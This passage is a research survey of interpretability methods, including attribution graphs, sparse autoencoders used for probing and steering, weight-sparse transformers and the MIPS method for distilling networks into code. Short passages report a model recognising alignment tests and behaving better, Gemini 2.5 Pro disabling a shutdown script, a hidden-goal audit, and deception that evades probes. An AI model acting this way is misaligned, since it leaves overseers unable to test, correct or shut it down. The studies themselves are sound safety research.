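Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this figure depends on which prompts they chose. The published examples all come from the successful cases, and even there the graphs explain only a small part of what the model did.

A graph also covers only one prompt, so it isn't yet a program. One could look for general rules by ignoring the latents' values and using only the fixed connection strengths between them. This works fairly well for addition, where, for example, the latents for numbers ending in 5 receive input from lookup latents for both 6+9 and 7+8. Elsewhere, many strong connections link latents that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues found more meaningful connections when they gave more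 weight to pairs that are often active together, but this weighting misses cases where one latent matters because it keeps another inactive.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can leave out the most interesting part of an explanation. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again later. The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed "Aunt" last time. The graph shows the earlier "Sally" leading to the predicted "Sally", but not why the head attended there. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option's letter but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945.

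In principle, one can also break an attention score into interactions between latents. The score is the product of one token's residual stream, a fixed weight matrix and the other token's residual stream. If each stream is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over all pairs of latents, one from each token. With 100 active latents on each side there are 10,000 pairs, so the hard part is finding a few that matter. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added interactions of this kind to attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* groups the interactions into a small number of directions and identifies some that match tokens by meaning or keep track of which items belong together.

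Error terms also leave gaps in the explanation, because nobody can interpret them and the graph does not trace them back to earlier nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. They could see latents related to refusing, but not what had activated them. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt's tokens without passing through error terms. In one representative pair of graphs for the same prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

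Later improvements have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a way to share a fixed budget of active latents among the layers. With 360 latents per token, this method raised the replacement score by an average of 0.04 across 100 prompts, compared with giving each layer a separate budget.

The model's own neurons may compare better with transcoders than the early results suggested. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed a baseline that used only the most strongly active neurons. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are essentially "neurons in disguise". It also reports that replacements built from the most active neurons, some with a learned correction, matched the original model's output probabilities substantially better than transcoders did. The two comparisons used different models and different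 rules for dropping neurons, so they don't settle which approach is better. If neurons are good enough, researchers could build graphs from parts that certainly exist in the model.

### Does the replacement work like the original?

Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent the model's steps even when they predict the MLP outputs correctly. For an analogy leading from Copenhagen to Denmark, separate transcoders found a path of seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers, while the cross-layer version reduced them to latents in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but if the original model passes information back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark, the graph leaves out those steps.

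The sparsity penalty can encourage this kind of mistake. Suppose the original network computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A cross-layer latent that detects A could produce both outputs by itself, so the penalty would apply to one active latent instead of two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose true steps are known. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps and still matched the network's behaviour. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary.

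Ameisen and colleagues compared how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They also removed latents one at a time from the original model on 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, especially about nearby steps, but long chains of steps need separate tests.

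### Training networks to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to explain. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which discourages spreading one concept over many neurons.

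They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) transformers with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

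In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the output. Unlike the original attribution graphs, this explanation shows why the head attends to the opening mark.

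A circuit for closing lists allowed an even better test. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough and one if it isn't. With 2 open brackets in 10 tokens the average is 0.2, and with 1 in 10 it is 0.1. But with 2 in 40 it is only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did make this mistake on long lists. The researchers also fooled it into adding a second bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Correctly predicting failures on new kinds of input is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a good score on familiar ones. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar method.

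Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar ability. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce a competitive frontier model. More complicated tasks also gave less tidy circuits, in which some concepts were still spread over several nodes. The researchers analysed three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

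A sparse model explains a dense one only if the two work alike. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains an existing model to make its attention sparse, and finds that the new attention patterns match the old ones only to a limited extent, though more than by chance. The extra training reorganises the computation, so a circuit found in the new model may not exist in the old one.

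Gao, Rajaram and colleagues address this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back at every layer. The training rewards correct output when part of the calculation runs in one model and the rest in the other. In a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers picked both signals by hand, and they call the results preliminary.

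## Do sparse features outperform simpler tools on practical tasks?

Some researchers judge SAEs by how well they perform practical tasks, such as flagging harmful requests or changing what a model writes about, compared with the simplest method that works.

For detection, that method is usually a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. For an activation x it computes

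p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the input has some property. Someone collects examples of harmful and harmless requests, say, and training adjusts the weights w and the bias b until the probabilities fit the labels.

For each latent, an SAE's encoder does nearly the same calculation as a linear probe, with ReLU or a similar function in place of σ. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A probe learns its weights from labels for one property, while an SAE learns them by reconstructing activations, so the probe should perform better when good labels are plentiful. Researchers hoped that SAEs would perform better when labels are scarce or misleading, because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to fit accidental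 patterns.

### Classification on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hope on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and saved the activation at the last token. For an SAE probe, they picked the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on those latents. They trained five baselines on the raw activations: logistic regression (the linear probe above), logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

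With enough SAE probes to choose from, one will beat the baselines on the test examples by luck. To avoid this, the researchers used separate validation examples to choose the best method for each task, then measured its score on the test examples. They did this once with only the baselines as candidates and once with SAE probes added. They scored methods by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Under label noise and distribution shift, validation scores predict test scores poorly, so in those settings they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

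| Condition | What the researchers varied | Average effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with, for example, a new language or altered names at test time | Often worse |

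In one failure under distribution shift, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French, because the latent doesn't activate on the French phrase at all.

In 2024, a team at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. The team used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent. Most of this gain came from using the whole text. When the baselines also used the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, SAE probes won 8.7 percent of the time. Across eight SAE designs, newer ones tended to score higher in probing, but the trend was too small to distinguish from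 chance.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on a task closer to what a developer needs. A classifier had to detect harmful intent in requests to a Gemma 2 chat model. Some harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests were made to look harmful, such as one asking how many words a dangerous question contains. The final test used new sources of requests, new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful, so a classifier that had only learned the tricks in the training data would fail.

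A linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 latents did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on the new kinds, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

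The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the best latents for separating the two classes seemed to detect question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions. If they hadn't fixed this, the linear probe might also have learned to rely on question marks.

Smith and colleagues then gave basic research on SAEs lower priority. They did not think their own result alone justified this, but other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They reasoned that if SAEs were a large advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the alternatives. They kept SAEs as a tool but suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

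### Can a faithful feature be a poor classifier?

A network that solves the odd-or-even task by flipping one bit has a single variable. A latent that matched this bit exactly would be a perfect feature, but it would be useless for detecting whether the first digit was a 1. Likewise, Gemma may not use harmful intent as a variable. If it doesn't, an SAE that correctly listed all of Gemma's variables would have no latent for harmful intent.

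A sparse probe can also fail when the evidence is spread across many features. Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones in 100 independent features, each shifted by only 0.3 standard deviations. A probe that adds up all 100 separates the two classes by 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.98 if the values follow a bell curve. A probe limited to 20 separates them by only 0.3 × √20 ≈ 1.3, for an AUC of about 0.83, even though every latent it uses correctly represents one of the features. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

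The "living room" latent might be faithful too. If Gemma represents the English phrase separately from the French one, the latent matches that representation and only its label is too broad.

One DeepMind result is harder to excuse because the probe wasn't limited to a few latents. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On the new kinds of request, its AUC was 0.048 lower than that of a probe on the original activation, or 0.039 lower when the SAE was trained further on chat data. The SAE had therefore lost some relevant information, so it is incomplete, though the latents it did find could still be correct.

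Conversely, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a useful predictor need not correspond to any variable that the original model uses.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations during generation to change the text it produces. With an SAE, one can do this by setting a latent to a high value or adding its decoder direction to the activations. A common alternative, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the result to the model's activations.

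*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The study also used the AUC to measure how well most of the methods detect a concept. In the table, LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

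| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Part of the SAEs' poor result is due to bad labels. The concepts came from automated labels of the SAEs' own latents, and if a label is wrong, the latent has to detect something it never responded to. Prompting worked directly from the description of the concept, and the remaining methods in the table learned each concept from labelled examples. When the researchers used those examples to choose the latent as well, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. (Even this is not very impressive, since a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914.)

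Better detection did not improve steering, however, and the linear probe steered worse than the SAEs. One possible reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can also change something else when added to the activation. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activation, and an unrelated background signal adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the background, so its weights are (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activation is the same as adding the concept twice and removing one unit of the background.

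Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They matched latents to the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", filtered out latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. This comparison favours SAEs, because the LoRA score comes from different concepts and the tags seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original labels. Prompting still scored higher than the latents overall, but the latents nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept, which is decent evidence that well-chosen latents affect the output as labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

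The gap can be large on other tasks too. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers in. Difference in means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Probes and steering vectors both require someone to name the concept first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda (2025) says that SAEs are quite good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but perform worse than simpler methods once the concept is known.

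Sparse features can help find faulty data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences and looked at where it disagreed with CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammar judgements. Many sentences that CoLA labels grammatical turned out to be ungrammatical. By a majority vote of three language models, 25 percent of 1,000 sampled labels were wrong, though the models may also have made errors. In another dataset, a punctuation latent showed that AI-written texts usually ended in a full stop, while human-written texts more often ended in a space.

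The researchers made the same two discoveries with ordinary logistic regression by examining the texts it scored highest or classified differently from the dataset's labels. But logistic regression gives only one direction per task, while an SAE gives several latents that can be examined separately, and public databases already contain descriptions of many latents.

Researchers have also used SAEs to discover things about models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the essay in which Nanda and his colleagues explained their change of strategy, lists several cases. Researchers studying false statements by language models came across latents that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answers to simple questions. In another study, researchers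 trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. The essay counts extracting such a goal among the successes of SAEs.

SAEs did less well in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. According to the essay, SAEs were no better at finding that direction than the simplest method, comparing activations on a single pair of prompts. The rise may not be due only to the model no longer recognising tests, since steering can have side effects, and some directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without causing any misbehaviour.

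Few of these discoveries come with a fair comparison to simpler tools, so it is hard to say how much the SAEs contributed. Reading what a model writes can also work well. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda's team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence to the prompt giving shutdown priority, the model always complied.

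### Should practical tasks be the test?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* draws general research advice from this experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and for a long time judged them by reconstruction and sparsity. They learned little from these measures because nobody knew how much error was acceptable, and learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. The essay therefore recommends choosing a long-term goal, such as catching a deceptive model, and then a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first.

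A proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly plans to lie would pass an easy test but miss careful deception. The proposal is less narrow than it may sound, though, because the task can itself be to understand a model, as in the search for a hidden goal.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended full reverse engineering a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

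Gao agrees that researchers need measurable progress, but he would measure the explanations themselves. For instance, researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written labels and measure how much performance falls. He admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind. He thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, while Nanda's team would ask what practical use a partial improvement has.

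A comment on the pragmatic essay adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful. This is a fair warning against demanding a use in advance, though the essay does allow a limited period of free exploration before researchers look for a task that confirms what they found. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also supports ambition, arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than biology because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because the part that needs explaining was learned in training rather than designed by people.

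A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that anyone can fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Another worries about practical methods such as probes, because developers who train a model until a probe stops detecting deception may teach it to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. A fuller explanation might be harder to evade and could show developers what to fix, but none exists yet for a large model.

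## How does MIPS turn a trained network into Python code?

MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, produces complete explanations, but only of very small networks. Michaud and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint subtitled "program synthesis via mechanistic interpretability". The journal *Entropy* published the work in December 2024 with the subtitle "Distilling Machine-Learned Algorithms into Code".

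As in any recurrent network, each hidden state is hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and each output is yᵢ = g(hᵢ), where xᵢ is the current input. Here the hidden state starts at zero, and f and g are small multilayer perceptrons. Formulas for f and g would explain the network on every input, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. MIPS looks for these formulas in four steps:

1. Train the smallest network that can do the task.
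2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form.
3. Replace its hidden states with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find short formulas that reproduce f and g on those numbers, and put them into a Python loop.

### Finding a small network

Five numbers determine the size of a network: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. The hidden state can have up to 128 entries, and f and g can each be up to 256 neurons wide and 3 layers deep. This allows 128 × 256 × 3 × 256 × 3 = 75,497,472 sizes. A one-layer function is affine, meaning it multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, without a ReLU.

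There are too many possible sizes to train a network of each, so Michaud and colleagues rank them. A shallow g has the highest priority, then a shallow f, a short hidden state, a narrow g and a narrow f. The search starts at position 65,536, where the hidden state has two entries and everything else is as small as possible. It trains five networks of that size from different random seeds. If none of them gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples, the search repeats this at a position about 19 percent further along. About 41 such jumps cover the whole ranking, so this part of the search trains roughly 200 networks at most. After a success, the search repeatedly halves the remaining interval to find the earliest position that works.

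The search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible network. Halving the interval is reliable only if every size ranked after a successful one also succeeds. But the ranking places a network with one hidden number and layers of 256 neurons just before one with two hidden numbers and single-neuron layers, which could easily be less capable. The search can also reject an adequate size if training happens to fail with all five seeds.

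A network can be perfectly accurate without producing exact outputs. In the network for bitwise OR, which should output 1 if at least one of two digits is 1, f and g are both affine, and no affine function computes OR exactly. The best affine approximation is 0.25 plus half the sum of the digits, which gives 0.25 for two zeros, 0.75 for a single one and 1.25 for two ones. Every output is wrong by 0.25, but rounding gives the right answer each time. Since the training loss is ½ ln(1 + error²), these errors would produce a loss of 0.0303, which matches the reported value.

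The program that MIPS extracts from this network checks whether the sum of the digits is greater than zero and stores one bit, but the network's hidden number must take three values, one for each possible sum. The program still describes the network correctly at a coarser level, just as a bit flip describes a network that counts ones.

### Rewriting the weights

Suppose a network has to output the sum of the last two inputs, and training produces these rules for its hidden numbers u and v:

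new u = u − v + x

new v = u − v

output = new u

On the inputs 3, 5 and 2, the hidden state (u, v) becomes (3, 0), (8, 3) and (7, 5), and the outputs are 3, 8 and 7. These are correct, but it isn't obvious why the rules work. If we define p = v and q = u − v, the same network becomes

new p = q

new q = x

output = new p + new q

Now q holds the current input and p the previous one.

The same change of coordinates is possible for any network of this kind. If f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b, and the first layer of g computes Uh + c, one can pick any invertible matrix A and replace h with h′ = Ah. The outputs stay the same if the weights change as follows:

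W′ = AWA⁻¹, V′ = AV, b′ = Ab, U′ = UA⁻¹

In the example, A has the rows (0, 1) and (1, −1). Training has no reason to prefer a readable choice of A, so MIPS converts the network to a standard version, called a normal form, by applying five operations in a fixed order:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions. This only makes the next operation numerically more stable.
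2. The Jordan normal form separates the hidden state, as far as possible, into parts that don't affect one another.
3. The Toeplitz operation simplifies how the input enters the hidden state.
4. De-biasing moves constants out of f and into g where this is possible.
5. Quantization rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

No choice of A makes W′ diagonal in this example, though that would be ideal because each hidden number would depend only on its own previous value. The hidden state must hold each input for only two steps, so W² is zero. The only diagonal matrix whose square is zero is the zero matrix, with which the hidden state would hold each input for only one step. The Jordan normal form also allows ones just above the diagonal. Here it gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which describes the queue in which p takes the value of q.

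Trained weights are never quite exact, and a small error can change which form a matrix can take. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0) is a queue if δ is zero. If δ is even slightly different from zero, the matrix has a diagonal form, but reaching it requires a completely different change of coordinates A. MIPS uses the queue form whenever the error is below 0.7. This tolerance is very generous, but it affects only the choice of coordinates, not the outputs.

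The Jordan normal form still leaves some choice of coordinates. For example, the input might enter both places in the queue, with new p = q + x and new q = 2x. The Toeplitz operation would switch to q* = q/2 and p* = p/2 − q/4, which changes the rules to new p* = q* and new q* = x, so the input enters in only one place. De-biasing moves a constant out of the state update and into g. If the rule were new p = q + 7, g could add the 7 instead, because p affects only the output and never a later state. MIPS also moves constants in directions that W almost erases. Both this and the final rounding can change the function slightly.

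If f contains ReLUs, MIPS ignores them when calculating W. The changes of coordinates are still valid because they alter only the layers that read or write the hidden state, but they may not simplify the network much.

These operations can make the extracted program much simpler. For example, when a network has to output the sum of the last five numbers, the program extracted without these operations contains lines such as "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". With the operations, the program is a queue with five places, and its output is a+b+c+d+e. However, the program printed in the appendix for this task is untidy, so the published programs don't all show the benefit. Michaud and colleagues report that the operations sometimes determined whether MIPS succeeded.

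### From clusters to bits

MIPS next runs the network on the training examples and collects its hidden states. When the network adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states form four tight clusters. If the small differences within a cluster don't matter, the network is a finite state machine with four states.

Four states can be written as two bits, but MIPS has to choose which cluster is 00, which is 01 and so on. It tries every assignment and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. With b bits there are 2ᵇ clusters and (2ᵇ)! assignments, which is 24 for two bits and 40,320 for three. In the shortest program for addition, one bit is the digit to output and the other is the carry. If we swapped the labels of the two clusters that have a carry, the program would have to compute the output from both bits instead of reading one of them.

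MIPS tries every assignment regardless of where the clusters lie. In some networks the clusters form a parallelogram, with each bit corresponding to a direction, but in others they look randomly arranged. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a tidy arrangement of bits is less useful to a network if the next operation on them is nonlinear anyway.

### From a lattice to whole numbers

Networks that add or remember whole numbers tend to have hidden states in a regular grid, or lattice. It is usually stretched and slanted, and it has gaps because some combinations of numbers never occur in the data. The integer autoencoder assigns a list of whole numbers k to each hidden state so that

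h = Ak + b

where A is here the matrix that describes the lattice. This has the same form as the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, with the columns of A as the directions. But the integer autoencoder uses no more coordinates than the hidden state has entries, and all of them are whole numbers.

With a single hidden number, the method only has to find a spacing. Suppose the network's hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from 1.7 leaves 0.2, so

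{1.7, 3.2, 6.2, 7.7} = 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2

and the hidden states stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value 4.7, which would stand for 3, didn't occur.

To find the spacing, MIPS uses Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. If the gaps are 4.5 and 3.0, dividing 4.5 by 3.0 leaves a remainder of 1.5. Dividing 3.0 by 1.5 leaves no remainder, so the spacing is 1.5.

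The starting point and the direction of counting are arbitrary. We could also describe the four states as 1.5 × {0, 1, 3, 4} + 1.7, or count downwards from the largest. This explains some strange constants in the extracted programs. For example, the program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input and outputs 884 minus the result. This gives the correct total, but a person would have started at zero and added.

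In two dimensions, the equivalent of the spacing is the area of the smallest parallelogram, or cell, that tiles the lattice. Suppose three of the differences between hidden states are r = (3, 3), s = (4, 2) and t = (2, 0). The parallelogram spanned by (a, b) and (c, d) has area |ad − bc|, which gives 6 for r and t, 4 for s and t, and 6 for r and s. The greatest common divisor of these areas is 2, so the smallest cell has area 2.

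MIPS finds the sides of this cell by running Euclid's algorithm on the areas and copying each step on the vectors:

1. Dividing the area 6 (from r and t) by the area 4 (from s and t) gives 1 with a remainder of 2.
2. The same step on the vectors is r − 1 × s = (−1, 1).
3. The parallelogram spanned by (−1, 1) and t = (2, 0) has the area 2, so these vectors span the smallest cell.
4. Adding (−1, 1) to (2, 0) gives the shorter vector (1, 1) and leaves the area unchanged.

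The lattice therefore has the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1). In these coordinates, r is (3, 0), s is (3, −1) and t is (1, −1). With more dimensions, volumes replace areas.

There is a shortcut if f is affine. Leaving out the constants, the hidden state is then

hᵢ = Vxᵢ + WVxᵢ₋₁ + W²Vxᵢ₋₂ + …

If the inputs are whole numbers, the vectors V, WV, W²V and so on are the directions of the lattice. MIPS keeps the longest ones. For the earlier rules with u and v, V is (1, 0), WV is (1, 1) and all later vectors are zero. After the inputs 3, 5 and 2, the hidden state is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1) = (7, 5), as before.

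### Choosing a lattice when the points are noisy

In a trained network, the points only lie close to a lattice, so Euclid's algorithm rarely ends with a remainder of exactly zero. MIPS treats any remainder below some tolerance as zero. It also uses only the points in a small region, since errors add up over many divisions. Nobody knows the right tolerance or the right size of the region in advance, so MIPS tries many combinations and keeps the lattice with the smallest description length:

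sum over all points of ln(1 + |k|²) + ln(1 + (error / 0.0001)²)

The logarithms measure, roughly, how many digits one needs to write down the coordinates and the remaining errors. Suppose the hidden states are 1.5083, 2.9847 and 6.0126, and the offset b is zero:

| Spacing | Coordinates | Cost of coordinates | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 151, 298, 601 | 34.2 | 19.9 | 54.1 |
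| 1.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 5.1 | 28.6 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 3.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 |

A finer lattice comes closer to the points but needs larger coordinates. The spacing of 1.5 gives the best total of error and coordinate size.

Even the best lattice can fit poorly, because the hidden states might not form a lattice. MIPS accepts a lattice only if its reconstruction error is below a threshold, where an error of 1 means no structure. According to the journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box*, any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 gives the same results.

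### From tables to formulas

Once the hidden states are bits or whole numbers, f and g are lookup tables. The table for f lists the new state for each combination of old state and input. MIPS then searches for a short formula that reproduces each table, which is called symbolic regression, using a different method for each kind of table.

When the variables are bits, MIPS first writes a formula that lists every case in which the result is 1. Such a formula always exists but is often long. For example, the new carry in binary addition is 1 for four of the eight combinations of the old carry and two digits, so this formula would have four parts joined by "or". But the carry depends only on how many of the three bits are 1. For functions with this symmetry, MIPS also writes a formula based on the sum of the bits, here "sum > 1", and keeps the shorter of the two.

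"Shortest" therefore means the shortest of the few formulas MIPS tries. One task is to keep a running total of the products of two digits, b and c, and output whether that total is odd. A person would write the new state as a ^ (b and c), where a is the old state and ^ is XOR. This function isn't symmetric in a, b and c, so MIPS prints a list of four cases instead.

For whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear function, fitting the coefficients by ordinary regression and rounding them. If this fails, it uses a brute-force search from AI Feynman, an earlier program. The search writes formulas in reverse Polish notation, where an operation follows the values it applies to. For example, "a b + 3 %" means the remainder when a + b is divided by 3.

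Each formula has a template of up to six symbols, in which 0 stands for a variable or constant, 1 for an operation on one value and 2 for an operation on two. The formula above has the template 00202. A template such as 02 is invalid because the operation has only one value. Only 38 templates are valid, but each can be filled in many ways. The six operations on one value include adding 1, changing the sign, taking the absolute value and testing for zero. The four operations on two values are addition, subtraction, multiplication and remainder. With a total of three variables and constants to choose from, 00202 alone gives 3³ × 4² = 432 formulas.

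MIPS compares each formula with 100 rows of data and stops at the first one that matches them all. If it finds none in the available time, it inserts the formula "a" as a placeholder, so the program runs but gives wrong answers.

### The binary adder

The last step inserts the formulas for f and g into a Python loop over the inputs. With clearer variable names and a few lines combined, the program for binary addition is:

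```
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    output = []
    for s_digit, t_digit in zip(s, t):
        output.append(carry ^ s_digit ^ t_digit)
        carry = carry + s_digit + t_digit > 1
    return output
```

The numbers have to start with their lowest digit. In four digits, 3 is then 1100 and 1 is 1000, and the program adds them as follows:

| Place | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
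|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 0010, which is 4 with the lowest digit first. This method of adding is the ripple-carry adder, a standard circuit in computer hardware. The training examples contained only the numbers and their sums, so the network learned to carry without being shown how. The language models discussed earlier appear to add without a carry.

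The version that MIPS prints also stores the output digit in the state, because g takes only the hidden state as input. This is why the hidden states formed four clusters, although the carry alone would need only two.

Michaud and colleagues then proved that the program is correct. They translated it into Dafny, a programming language with an automated prover that checks a program against statements of what it should do, and added the necessary statements by hand. They say the proof covers any binary numbers, but the specification in the appendix is for ten-digit numbers and drops the carry out of the last digit. A computer could also check all of the roughly one million pairs of such numbers, so the proof mainly demonstrates that one can verify extracted code.

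### Earlier ways to extract state machines

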